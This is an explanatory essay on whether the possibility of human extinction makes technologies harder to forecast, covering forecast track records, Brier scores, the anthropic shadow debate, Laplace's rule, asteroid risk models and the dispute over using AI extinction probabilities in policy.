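# Does the threat of human extinction make a technology harder to forecast?

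## The question, and how long-range forecasts are normally checked

Technology forecasting means estimating which inventions will appear, when, and with what effects. Firms forecast to plan factories and research budgets, mostly looking one to five years ahead. Armed forces often look further because a major weapons programme can take two decades from concept to first service. A smaller body of work covers transformative technologies, which would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

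Some people who study such technologies think that one or more of them could end humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which people never recover. A catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Studies use different thresholds for that share, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the threshold is given.

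Forecasts about technologies that could cause human extinction attract two kinds of doubt, which are easy to confuse. A reader may distrust a forecast about engineered viruses in 2060 because 2060 is far off, because nobody knows which laboratory methods will work, or because governments may react in unforeseen ways. These doubts apply equally to a forecast about batteries in 2060. The reader may also distrust the virus forecast for reasons specific to extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count, and nobody would be left to correct a mistaken forecast of survival. The question is whether this second set of problems adds to the ordinary unreliability of long-range forecasts, and if so, how much.

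### Ordinary grounds for trusting a forecast

The simplest way to defend a probability is to count how often the event occurred in a set of past cases. The set is called the reference class, and the frequency is the base rate. The choice of class can matter more than the counting. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) needed a base rate for countries that openly become nuclear powers. They listed only plausible candidates, such as states with a past or present weapons programme. They found five changes of status over 25 years among 42 entries on two lists, a base rate of 12%. If they had put all 200 or so states on both lists, the same five changes would have given a base rate of little more than 1%.

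Forecasters can use a model instead, provided that someone has tested it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) examined simple statistical models of economic variables. One was the random walk, which takes today's value as the best guess for every later date. The models' probabilities matched real outcomes reasonably well at horizons of 10 and 25 years. That comparison makes the models credible, and a more sophisticated model without one would be less credible.

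The remaining ground is the forecaster's own track record, and this needs a way of marking. Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 90% to ten separate events, and nine of them happen. Her forecasts are well calibrated: things to which she gives 90% happen about 90% of the time. The Brier score marks each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

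Brier score = (forecast − result)²

Each of her nine hits scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and her one miss scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average is 0.09. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. One who gave the 12% base rate to every country on the nuclear lists would be perfectly calibrated, even though she gave Pakistan and Sweden the same probability. Her Brier score would be about 0.10, and a forecaster who knows something about the countries should do better.

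All of these grounds depend on observed outcomes, which are scarce for long horizons. Most forecasts in Tetlock's best-known tournament, the Good Judgment Project, ran for one to six months. Whether skill at that range carries over to decades is an open question. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to investigate it with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), as described in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

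### The record beyond ten years

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reported that he could learn little from the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them are missing or contradict each other. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to measure calibration. Most exercises also lacked a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, and without one a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser found little evidence that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since the organisers of even the most prominent exercises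 apparently never went back to check. He also had trouble learning from a new study he commissioned from the team behind one of the more transparent reviews.

Published success rates for technology forecasts range from 14% to about 76%. The low figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Each forecast named a year, and Fye and colleagues counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. A 20-year forecast could therefore miss by up to six years. By that standard, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of those for 11 years or more. Forecasts by experts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen, while those made with quantitative methods were the most accurate about when.

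The high figure comes from two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior Army scientists score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. This standard was more lenient than requiring a forecast to come true within a dated window. A technology counted if any developed country had a tested prototype by 2020, or if it was on sale or in experimental use. The figure rises to 81% if half-right statements count as right, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising line of research. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) gave the accuracy as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

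Futurists' scores also depend on who marks their predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be 86% accurate. Luu, in *Futurist Predictions*, checked the list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for that claim and found 7% accurate. To help judge whether long-range forecasts about AI are worth taking seriously, Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, had a research firm mark the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, most of them for 30 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable, but he concedes that there is no clear benchmark for "good" and that others could interpret them differently.

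Forecasts about computing did better than others in three reviews, even though the reviews scored forecasts differently. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a 1967 list of a hundred innovations that its compilers thought very likely by 2000. Albright's panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, though their data did not explain why. Albright suggests that computing already had steady trends in cost and capability by 1967, which forecasters could extend. If he is right, a technology without such a trend is harder to forecast over the same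 number of years.

The Army study has two gaps that matter for technologies that might end humanity. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. They call the second gap a profound limitation, since a country can suffer a catastrophic surprise from a technology nobody forecast. They also marked only whether a technology existed, because the use of a weapon depends on wars and politics, which they wanted to keep separate from the technology. The 0.76 therefore measures only how well the forecasts predicted arrival. Extinction would result from what a technology does after it arrives, with people and governments involved, so the record of political forecasting is probably the closer guide.

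The best available evidence is a study by Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The answers were subjective probabilities, numbers that express a person's degree of belief, whether or not they are based on a frequency or a model. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts. The table gives the average Brier scores for the forecasts and for two mechanical rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other always gives the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

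| Question and horizon | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
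| Border changes, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell on both subjects as the time horizon lengthened, but the forecasters still beat both rules at 25 years. Specialists had a real advantage over generalists on nuclear weapons but none on borders. On nuclear questions over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that took place and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists.

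This is some evidence, though thin, against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is hopeless. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the five nuclear "changes" involve only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which are counted twice. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they suspect a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, describes its horizons of up to 25 years as medium-term.

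Tetlock and colleagues also avoided very rare events. They chose subjects in which change had a base rate between 5% and 25% over 25 years. Their forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. On that scale, a forecaster who believes a disaster has a 4% chance gives the same answer as one who believes it is impossible. So a good score in this study is not evidence that a forecaster can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

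### The survivable case

None of these studies was designed to show what the threat of extinction adds, since none compares forecasts that differ only in how bad the worst outcome could be. A thought experiment can make that comparison by keeping the technology, its inventors, its novelty and its distance in time the same, and changing only the worst outcome, to a disaster from which humanity recovers (the survivable case). If a difficulty is just as large in the survivable case, it comes from forecasting new technology in general, not from the threat of extinction. If the difficulty disappears, the threat of extinction caused it. If it shrinks, the threat was making an ordinary problem worse.

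A vague forecast such as "Advanced viruses will pose a grave danger by 2060" cannot be scored, whether the danger is to a city or to the human species. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, and put that question in its own category because the base rate since Hiroshima and Nagasaki was zero. Humanity could survive the use of one such weapon, so a forecaster can evidently lack precedents without any threat of extinction, though this does not show that the shortage is equally bad in both cases.

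The comparison is imperfect because changing the worst outcome could also change the path towards it. People who believed that a technology could kill everyone might regulate it sooner, or study it harder, than people who expected a disaster they could recover from. Any such reaction is part of the effect of the extinction threat on the forecast.

The same test applies to the difficulties people raise most often: humanity's record of survival so far, the lack of precedents, the long chains of events between a technology and extinction, the problem of scoring such forecasts, and failures of imagination. It also applies to the usual historical comparisons, which are nuclear weapons, plague and climate change.

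The question has three broad possible answers. Extinction might make forecasting harder in kind, so that one or more of the usual reasons to trust a forecast no longer apply and better data or more practice would not restore them. It might make forecasting harder only in degree, so that forecasters use the same methods with fewer cases and larger errors, and widen the range of their estimates accordingly. Or it might make forecasting no harder, and in some respects easier. Extinction is at least a sharply defined event, unlike "reliable weather forecasts", and it may be simpler to put limits on what could kill everyone than to predict how a smaller disaster would unfold. The answer could also differ from one difficulty to the next, in which case the overall answer would depend on which difficulties harm forecasts most.

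## What humanity's survival so far says about future risk

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, but nobody could have found a different record. If a volcano or an asteroid had killed all of our ancestors, no one would be here to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence reaches us only if someone was there to observe it. It complicates the obvious inference from our survival, which is that extinction is improbable in any given year and that a forecaster needs strong reasons to predict it. The anthropic shadow is the set of catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past, because they would have prevented the observer's existence.

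Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered an extreme case. Suppose some cosmic process sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years. Life on Earth would have needed extraordinary luck to last nearly four billion years, but anyone able to ask about the risk would live on a planet that had been that lucky. They argued that Earth's survival therefore does not seem to rule out even this hypothesis.

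### How large the bias could be

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of events that destroy their observers. The calculation behind this claim also appears in Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, which uses the example of a volcanic eruption like Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. P is the chance of such an eruption in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives one.

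Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption and everyone survives. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, of which 50 have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. In general:

frequency that survivors should expect = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose an event has a one in two chance of happening and, when it happens, kills everyone nine times in ten. Survivors who took the past frequency at face value would estimate its chance 5.5 times too low. The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier. For rare events it approaches 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the event, so a rare event that is just as deadly would look about ten times rarer than it is. If Q is zero, survivors always find a frequency of zero, whatever the real danger. Ćirković concluded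 that the possibility of such events destroys any confidence in predictions based on past occurrences.

### Why the bias may cancel out

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The formula starts from a known P and gives the frequency that survivors will find, whereas a forecaster has to estimate P from the frequency. She also knows that people survived, which is much more probable where eruptions are rare.

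For an example that uses both facts, suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They compare the hypotheses that P is 1/2 and that P is 1/11, with Q still at 0.1.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which hypothesis gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
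| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row is the anthropic shadow. Once people take their survival for granted, a single eruption points to a higher chance than one in 11. The top row is stronger evidence in the other direction. The net result of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips, so people can use the observed frequency of eruptions. Thomas thinks that people who argue for the shadow neglect the top row, like a doctor who interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

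He reaches the same conclusion through a series of cases. Jacob flips a coin many times and estimates its chance of heads from the share of heads he sees. He then repeats the exercise with his dog in the room. The dog has a known chance of barking when it sees heads, but on this occasion it never barks. Its silence would suggest that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

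Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies eruptions on Earth and learns that none has been fatal to humanity. In this case, eruptions correspond to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. Jill would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so her own survival gives her no reason to doubt her evidence, and she should trust the frequency as Jacob does. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history as Jill. Unlike her, he could not have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past. Thomas argues that this makes no difference, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and Jack and Jill have the same evidence about eruptions.

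Believers in the anthropic shadow might compare Jack to someone whose fishing net has six-inch holes. The net catches only big fish, so the catch is no evidence about whether the pond also has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, Jack's existence so late in Earth's history is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, because he is more likely to exist if they are.

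The same reasoning applies to events that nobody could survive. Jack is certain to find none in the past, but he should still conclude that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, just as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

### What a defender of the shadow must assume

The remaining dispute is about self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. Jack and Jill agree on every fact about the world, so anyone who thinks they should reach different estimates must hold that "I am Jack" is evidence about eruptions. Thomas can't see how it could be. Given only their shared evidence, each could be either Jack or Jill, and the natural view is that these are equally likely whatever the value of P.

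A defender could object to the step from Jacob's dog to Jill, because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live and barking does not. Thomas assumes that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, however many people exist as a result. If someone applied that principle before knowing who she was, learning her identity would then favour worlds with fewer people. This reasoning is a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in human history that extinction is nearer than we would otherwise think.

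Neither of these moves yet gives the full factor of 5.5. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) asked what would, and imagined a planet where a catastrophe kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky tend to have fewer catastrophes than average in their past, but the blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel. A defender of the anthropic shadow can block this cancellation for extinction by saying that people should treat their own existence as certain, however dangerous the world is. That would amount to deleting the top row of the table above.

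Crisford tests this by imagining two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If her survival is no evidence about which gun she has, she has no reason to keep it for a second round. Yet players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a one in 1,000 chance. Jonas Moss argued in the comments that survival is no evidence, because nobody ever finds themselves dead. He changed his mind when he saw that he was treating survival as certain when estimating the risk but as uncertain when deciding what to do.

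Another defence assumes there are many inhabited planets. Some observers would then survive even if catastrophes were frequent, so the existence of survivors would be weak evidence about the risk. Crisford points out that this works only if people regard themselves as randomly chosen from observers at the same point in their planet's history. He finds the choice of that group arbitrary, and it is unclear what "the same point" means for a planet with a different past. It could mean the same time since the planet formed, since life began, or since someone first used language.

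The better-known rules for self-locating evidence do not produce an anthropic shadow on a single planet. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random observer in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, they also count their own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. Trammell applied both rules to an example in a comment on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. In the example, the world lasts two years at most, and the chance of extinction after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Under both rules, someone alive in the second year should lower her probability for the more dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 36%. To stay at 50%, she would have to suppose that chance first picked the year she lives in and then picked a world with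 someone alive in that year, without changing the odds between the hypotheses. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the two rules give different answers when there is a second planet. The self-sampling assumption then gives 38.5% and the self-indication assumption 35.7%. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, and both figures are still well below 50%. Scott Alexander, who was doubtful at first, gave up the claim that the shadow follows without any strange assumptions. He left open the weaker claim that it might hold if there are many planets and people accept odd rules about which observers to count.

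Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Thomas by October 2026, but the underlying question is still open in neighbouring fields. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) depends on treating the existence of life as evidence, and acknowledges that others would assume it from the start. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) attempts to derive the right formula for problems of this kind.

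Thomas has the better of the argument, at least for a forecaster who has only Earth's record to go on.

 

If he is wrong, the size of the error depends on Q, the probability that humanity would survive the event. When survival is certain, Q is 1, the formula gives P, and there is no shadow. The shadow is also slight for most events that are dangerous but unlikely to kill everyone. For example, if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a rare event, survivors would underestimate its probability by a factor of only about 1.1. So even a convinced defender of the shadow should make large corrections only for events that would usually kill everyone.

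### How far the record limits natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the extinction risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

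Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked for selection effects. Only a species that has developed something like science can examine its own past, and developing science takes time. If science depends on a single chance step, correcting for this never changes the limits by more than a factor of two, however improbable the step. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually early, so they would have a short history. The record becomes uninformative only if science needs a long period of preparation whose length is fixed or nearly fixed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks no correction is needed, because the long preparation is something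 scientists discovered about the past, and surviving it is evidence of a low extinction rate.

Mammal fossils and asteroid impacts also suggest that the natural risk of human extinction is low. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within their limits on the human extinction rate. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once in six million years.

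Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that did not rely on Earth's survival. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that the average time between sterilising events is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. Thomas used Earth's survival directly and got a minimum of 4.5 billion years at the level comparable to their 95%. The dispute about the anthropic shadow therefore makes little practical difference for natural risks, since both sides estimate a very low risk.

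### Technologies without a long record

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. For almost all of the 200,000 years, nobody could build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus, so surviving those years is no evidence of how dangerous they are. According to both studies, the limits do not generally cover risks that people create.

Particle accelerators are an exception. Some physicists had worried that collisions in a new machine might destroy the planet, but cosmic rays cause equivalent collisions in nature. An official report estimated that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimated that the accelerator risk was at most one in a trillion per year. Natural diseases are an intermediate case, because modern travel may spread them further than in the past. Snyder-Beattie and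 colleagues calculate that for the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease to exceed 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 under their most optimistic limit. If a technology does something nature has never done, there is no natural record from which to estimate its risk in this way.

That leaves only the technology's own short record. The traditional way to use it is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this rule, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n+2) chance of happening on the next one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 80 calendar years from 1946 to 2025 counts as a trial, the chance of such use in 2026 is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

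The rule depends on a prior, meaning what the forecaster believed before looking at the record. Laplace's prior treats every possible yearly chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In effect it adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear attack and one without. Other priors correspond to other imaginary years:

| Imaginary years added to the 80 real ones | Chance of a nuclear attack next year |
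|---|---|
| 1 with an attack, 1 without (Laplace's rule) | 1/82, or 1.2% |
| Half a year with, half a year without | 0.5/81, or 0.6% |
| 1 with, 99 without | 1/180, or 0.6% |
| 10 with, 90 without | 10/180, or 5.6% |

The highest answer is ten times the lowest, and the 80 years cannot settle which prior was right.

The unit of time matters too, though less over short periods. For the next ten years, the rule gives 11% if the forecaster counts in years and 10% if she counts eight decades as eight trials. For the next 80 years, it gives 50% if she counts in years and 33% if she counts the whole period since 1945 as a single trial. With a brand-new technology, n is zero and the forecast depends entirely on the unit, because the rule gives a 50% chance of disaster in the first unit, whether that is a year, a decade or a century.

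A forecaster would have the same trouble with the prior and the unit if the worst outcome were an accident that killed a thousand people. But such an accident can be recorded, and the estimate then rises. One nuclear attack in 80 years, for example, would raise the rule's estimate from 1/82 to 2/82. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so its count stays at zero and the estimate can only fall as the years pass.

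The rule also assigns the same probability to a disaster and its worse versions if none of them has happened. No nuclear attack, no nuclear war that killed a billion people and no extinction by nuclear war has occurred since 1945, so the rule gives each a 1/82 chance of happening next year. But extinction by nuclear war must be less likely than nuclear war itself, because many other things would also have to happen. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the probability of extinction another way.

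### Have prophecies of doom always failed?

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. Many conclude that they can ignore the latest warning too, and their reasoning is partly sound. If someone confidently named a date and was wrong, her method deserves less trust the next time. Survivors were bound to see every such prediction fail, but their survival is still evidence that the danger was lower than she claimed, for the reason Thomas gives.

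Humanity's survival is weaker evidence against people who gave modest probabilities. If ten independent dangers each had a 5% chance of ending humanity, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them did, so survival would be the likely result even though all ten warnings were correct. The number of failed prophecies also matters little in itself, because a hundred prophecies about the same year are all tested by the same outcome.

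Suppose that 500 separate prophecies have failed, which is a generous count, and that the latest is no better than the others. Laplace's rule gives the latest a 1/502 chance of being right, or 0.2%, which is about twice the probable limit on natural extinction risk for a whole century. A worthless prophecy, like a smoke alarm that goes off every day whether or not there is a fire, is no evidence either way, so it is no reason to lower the estimate that a forecaster would have made without it.

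How much evidence a warning provides depends on how often people give such warnings when no disaster is coming and how often they give them when one is. People can learn both rates for survivable disasters. For example, millions of people lived to see that a 1910 warning of a great European war was right. For extinction, people can learn only the first rate, because nobody would be left to count the warnings that were right.

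## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

There are no past human extinctions to count, so a forecaster who wants more than a guess must either count events that resemble extinction and use their frequency, or model the process that would cause extinction and calculate its probability. Both methods work for some dangers, but whether either works for AI is disputed.

### Choosing what to count

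As the lists of possible nuclear powers showed, the same events can give very different base rates depending on the reference class. A narrower class is not always better. An insurer assessing a driver could count crashes only among drivers her age in her city. They resemble her more than drivers in general do, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only her. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, and no general rule solves it.

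Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate. When Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left, but Tetlock pointed out that an exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than any of these.

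Forecasters have tried at least three reference classes for human extinction from AI: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Each class gives a different rough estimate. The fossil rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02% per species per century. Humanity has survived two transformations, the agricultural and the industrial, so Laplace's rule gives a one in four chance that the next will be fatal. If there have been 1,000 deadly accidents and none ended humanity, the same rule gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next accident will. These figures can't be compared directly because they are chances per century, per transformation and per accident. To compare them, a forecaster would have to know how many transformations or accidents to expect from AI.

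The classes also leave out most of what worries people about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, and whether people would lose control of it. Fossils and factory accidents provide no evidence about either question. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past disasters and breakthroughs can offer qualitative lessons, but don't think those lessons can justify a numerical probability.

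### Asteroids, where a model mostly works

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroid impacts, which are a purely physical process. Small impacts are common enough to observe. Satellites record small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere, and *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the asteroids near Earth, cites an estimate that one about 10 metres across arrives every ten years, give or take a factor of two.

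For larger asteroids, astronomers use telescope surveys, correct for the objects the surveys miss, and calculate how often such orbits meet Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated the paths of five million asteroids, each roughly 140 metres across or larger, over 150 years. Three hit Earth, a chance of about four in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying this by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of that size gives one impact about every 11,000 years. Three hits is a small sample, and the interval would have been about 17,000 years with two hits or 8,000 with four.

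The number of asteroids falls steeply with size, roughly according to a power law, so each doubling of the diameter divides the number by about the same factor. Astronomers can extend this curve to estimate the frequency of impacts that nobody has seen.

| Diameter of asteroid | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 years |
| 140 m | 11,000 years |
| 1 km | 650,000 years |
| 5 km | 30 million years |
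| 10 km | 100 million years |

The figure for 1 km comes from *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025), which also estimates from lunar craters that asteroids of this size hit Earth about 12 times as often as the Moon. Earth presents about 13 times the Moon's area, so the two methods agree well. The last two figures come from Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*. They are less certain, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an interval of six million years for 5 km asteroids.

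The remaining step is to work out how large an asteroid must be to cause global harm. According to Boslough, the first thorough assessment, in 1994, used observations of nuclear explosions to estimate the damage from smaller impacts. For larger ones, it assumed a threshold of about 1.5 km, above which dust and climate effects would kill at least a quarter of humanity. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave 3 km as the best estimate of the threshold. This was a large revision, because an asteroid twice as wide has about eight times the mass.

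The calculation is much weaker for global effects than for impact frequencies. *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2019) described NASA's standard model of global effects as based completely on assumptions, with no specific physics behind it, and found that the risk estimates depended most on the point at which global effects begin. Boslough doubts that they begin at one definite size, because an asteroid that causes years of darkness if it hits one place might do little global harm if it lands in a deep ocean. He also says that nobody can calculate how big an asteroid would have to be to wipe out humanity. Asteroids are probably the best understood global risk, but Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe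 Threshold* (2018) that even they are poorly understood once the effects on people are included.

The model gives a good estimate of how often asteroids hit Earth but a poor one of how often an impact would end humanity. It still puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction. Even if every impact by an asteroid wider than 1 km killed everyone, the risk would be only about 0.015% per century. The present risk is lower still, since astronomers have found most of the large asteroids and none of those is on course to hit Earth. Nobody has a comparable limit for AI, because nobody can work out how often dangerous AI systems will appear.

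### Should governments use the numbers for AI?

Some people have modeled AI progress by assuming that an AI system with human abilities would need about as many computations as a human brain, then estimating when computers will be able to supply them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far less reliable than those about asteroids, and they point out that the result has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

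They argue that without a suitable reference class or a tested theory, the published probabilities of extinction from AI are "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's track record doesn't help, they think, because scoring cannot reveal who is good at estimating very rare events. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

That conclusion depends on a view about government as well as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who want to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for instance, must be able to explain the risk to the people the restriction would hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to researchers or companies using such forecasts. They also largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that it is fine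 in principle to give a probability to a unique event. They think these particular estimates lack support, but they allow that this could change.

Defenders of extinction forecasts can point out that every event is unique if described in enough detail. Each country that acquired nuclear weapons did so for its own reasons, yet the forecasters in Tetlock's 25-year study did better than the base rate. This shows that a forecaster can be useful without a perfect reference class. But it only weakly supports forecasts of extinction, because Tetlock's forecasters could compare each country with others that had tried to build a bomb.

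A better reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written a year before the essay, makes this case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. The engineers had too few trials to calculate the risk, and NASA still had to choose whether to launch. The paper argues that imprecise and contested expert judgements are unavoidable in such cases, because doing nothing is also a choice.

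A decision can imply a probability. Suppose a safety rule would delay a new medicine and so cause 1,000 deaths, but would halve the chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. On average, the rule saves more lives than it loses if the chance of the accident without the rule is above 1 in 5,000. Officials who want to save as many lives as possible and still reject the rule are acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if they refuse to name a number.

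Narayanan and Kapoor respond that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. Governments can choose such policies without knowing the probability. But this doesn't settle whether to adopt expensive policies that are worthwhile only if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader rightly objected in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides. The claim that restrictions raise the risk is also a judgement about extinction, and no better reference class or theory supports it.

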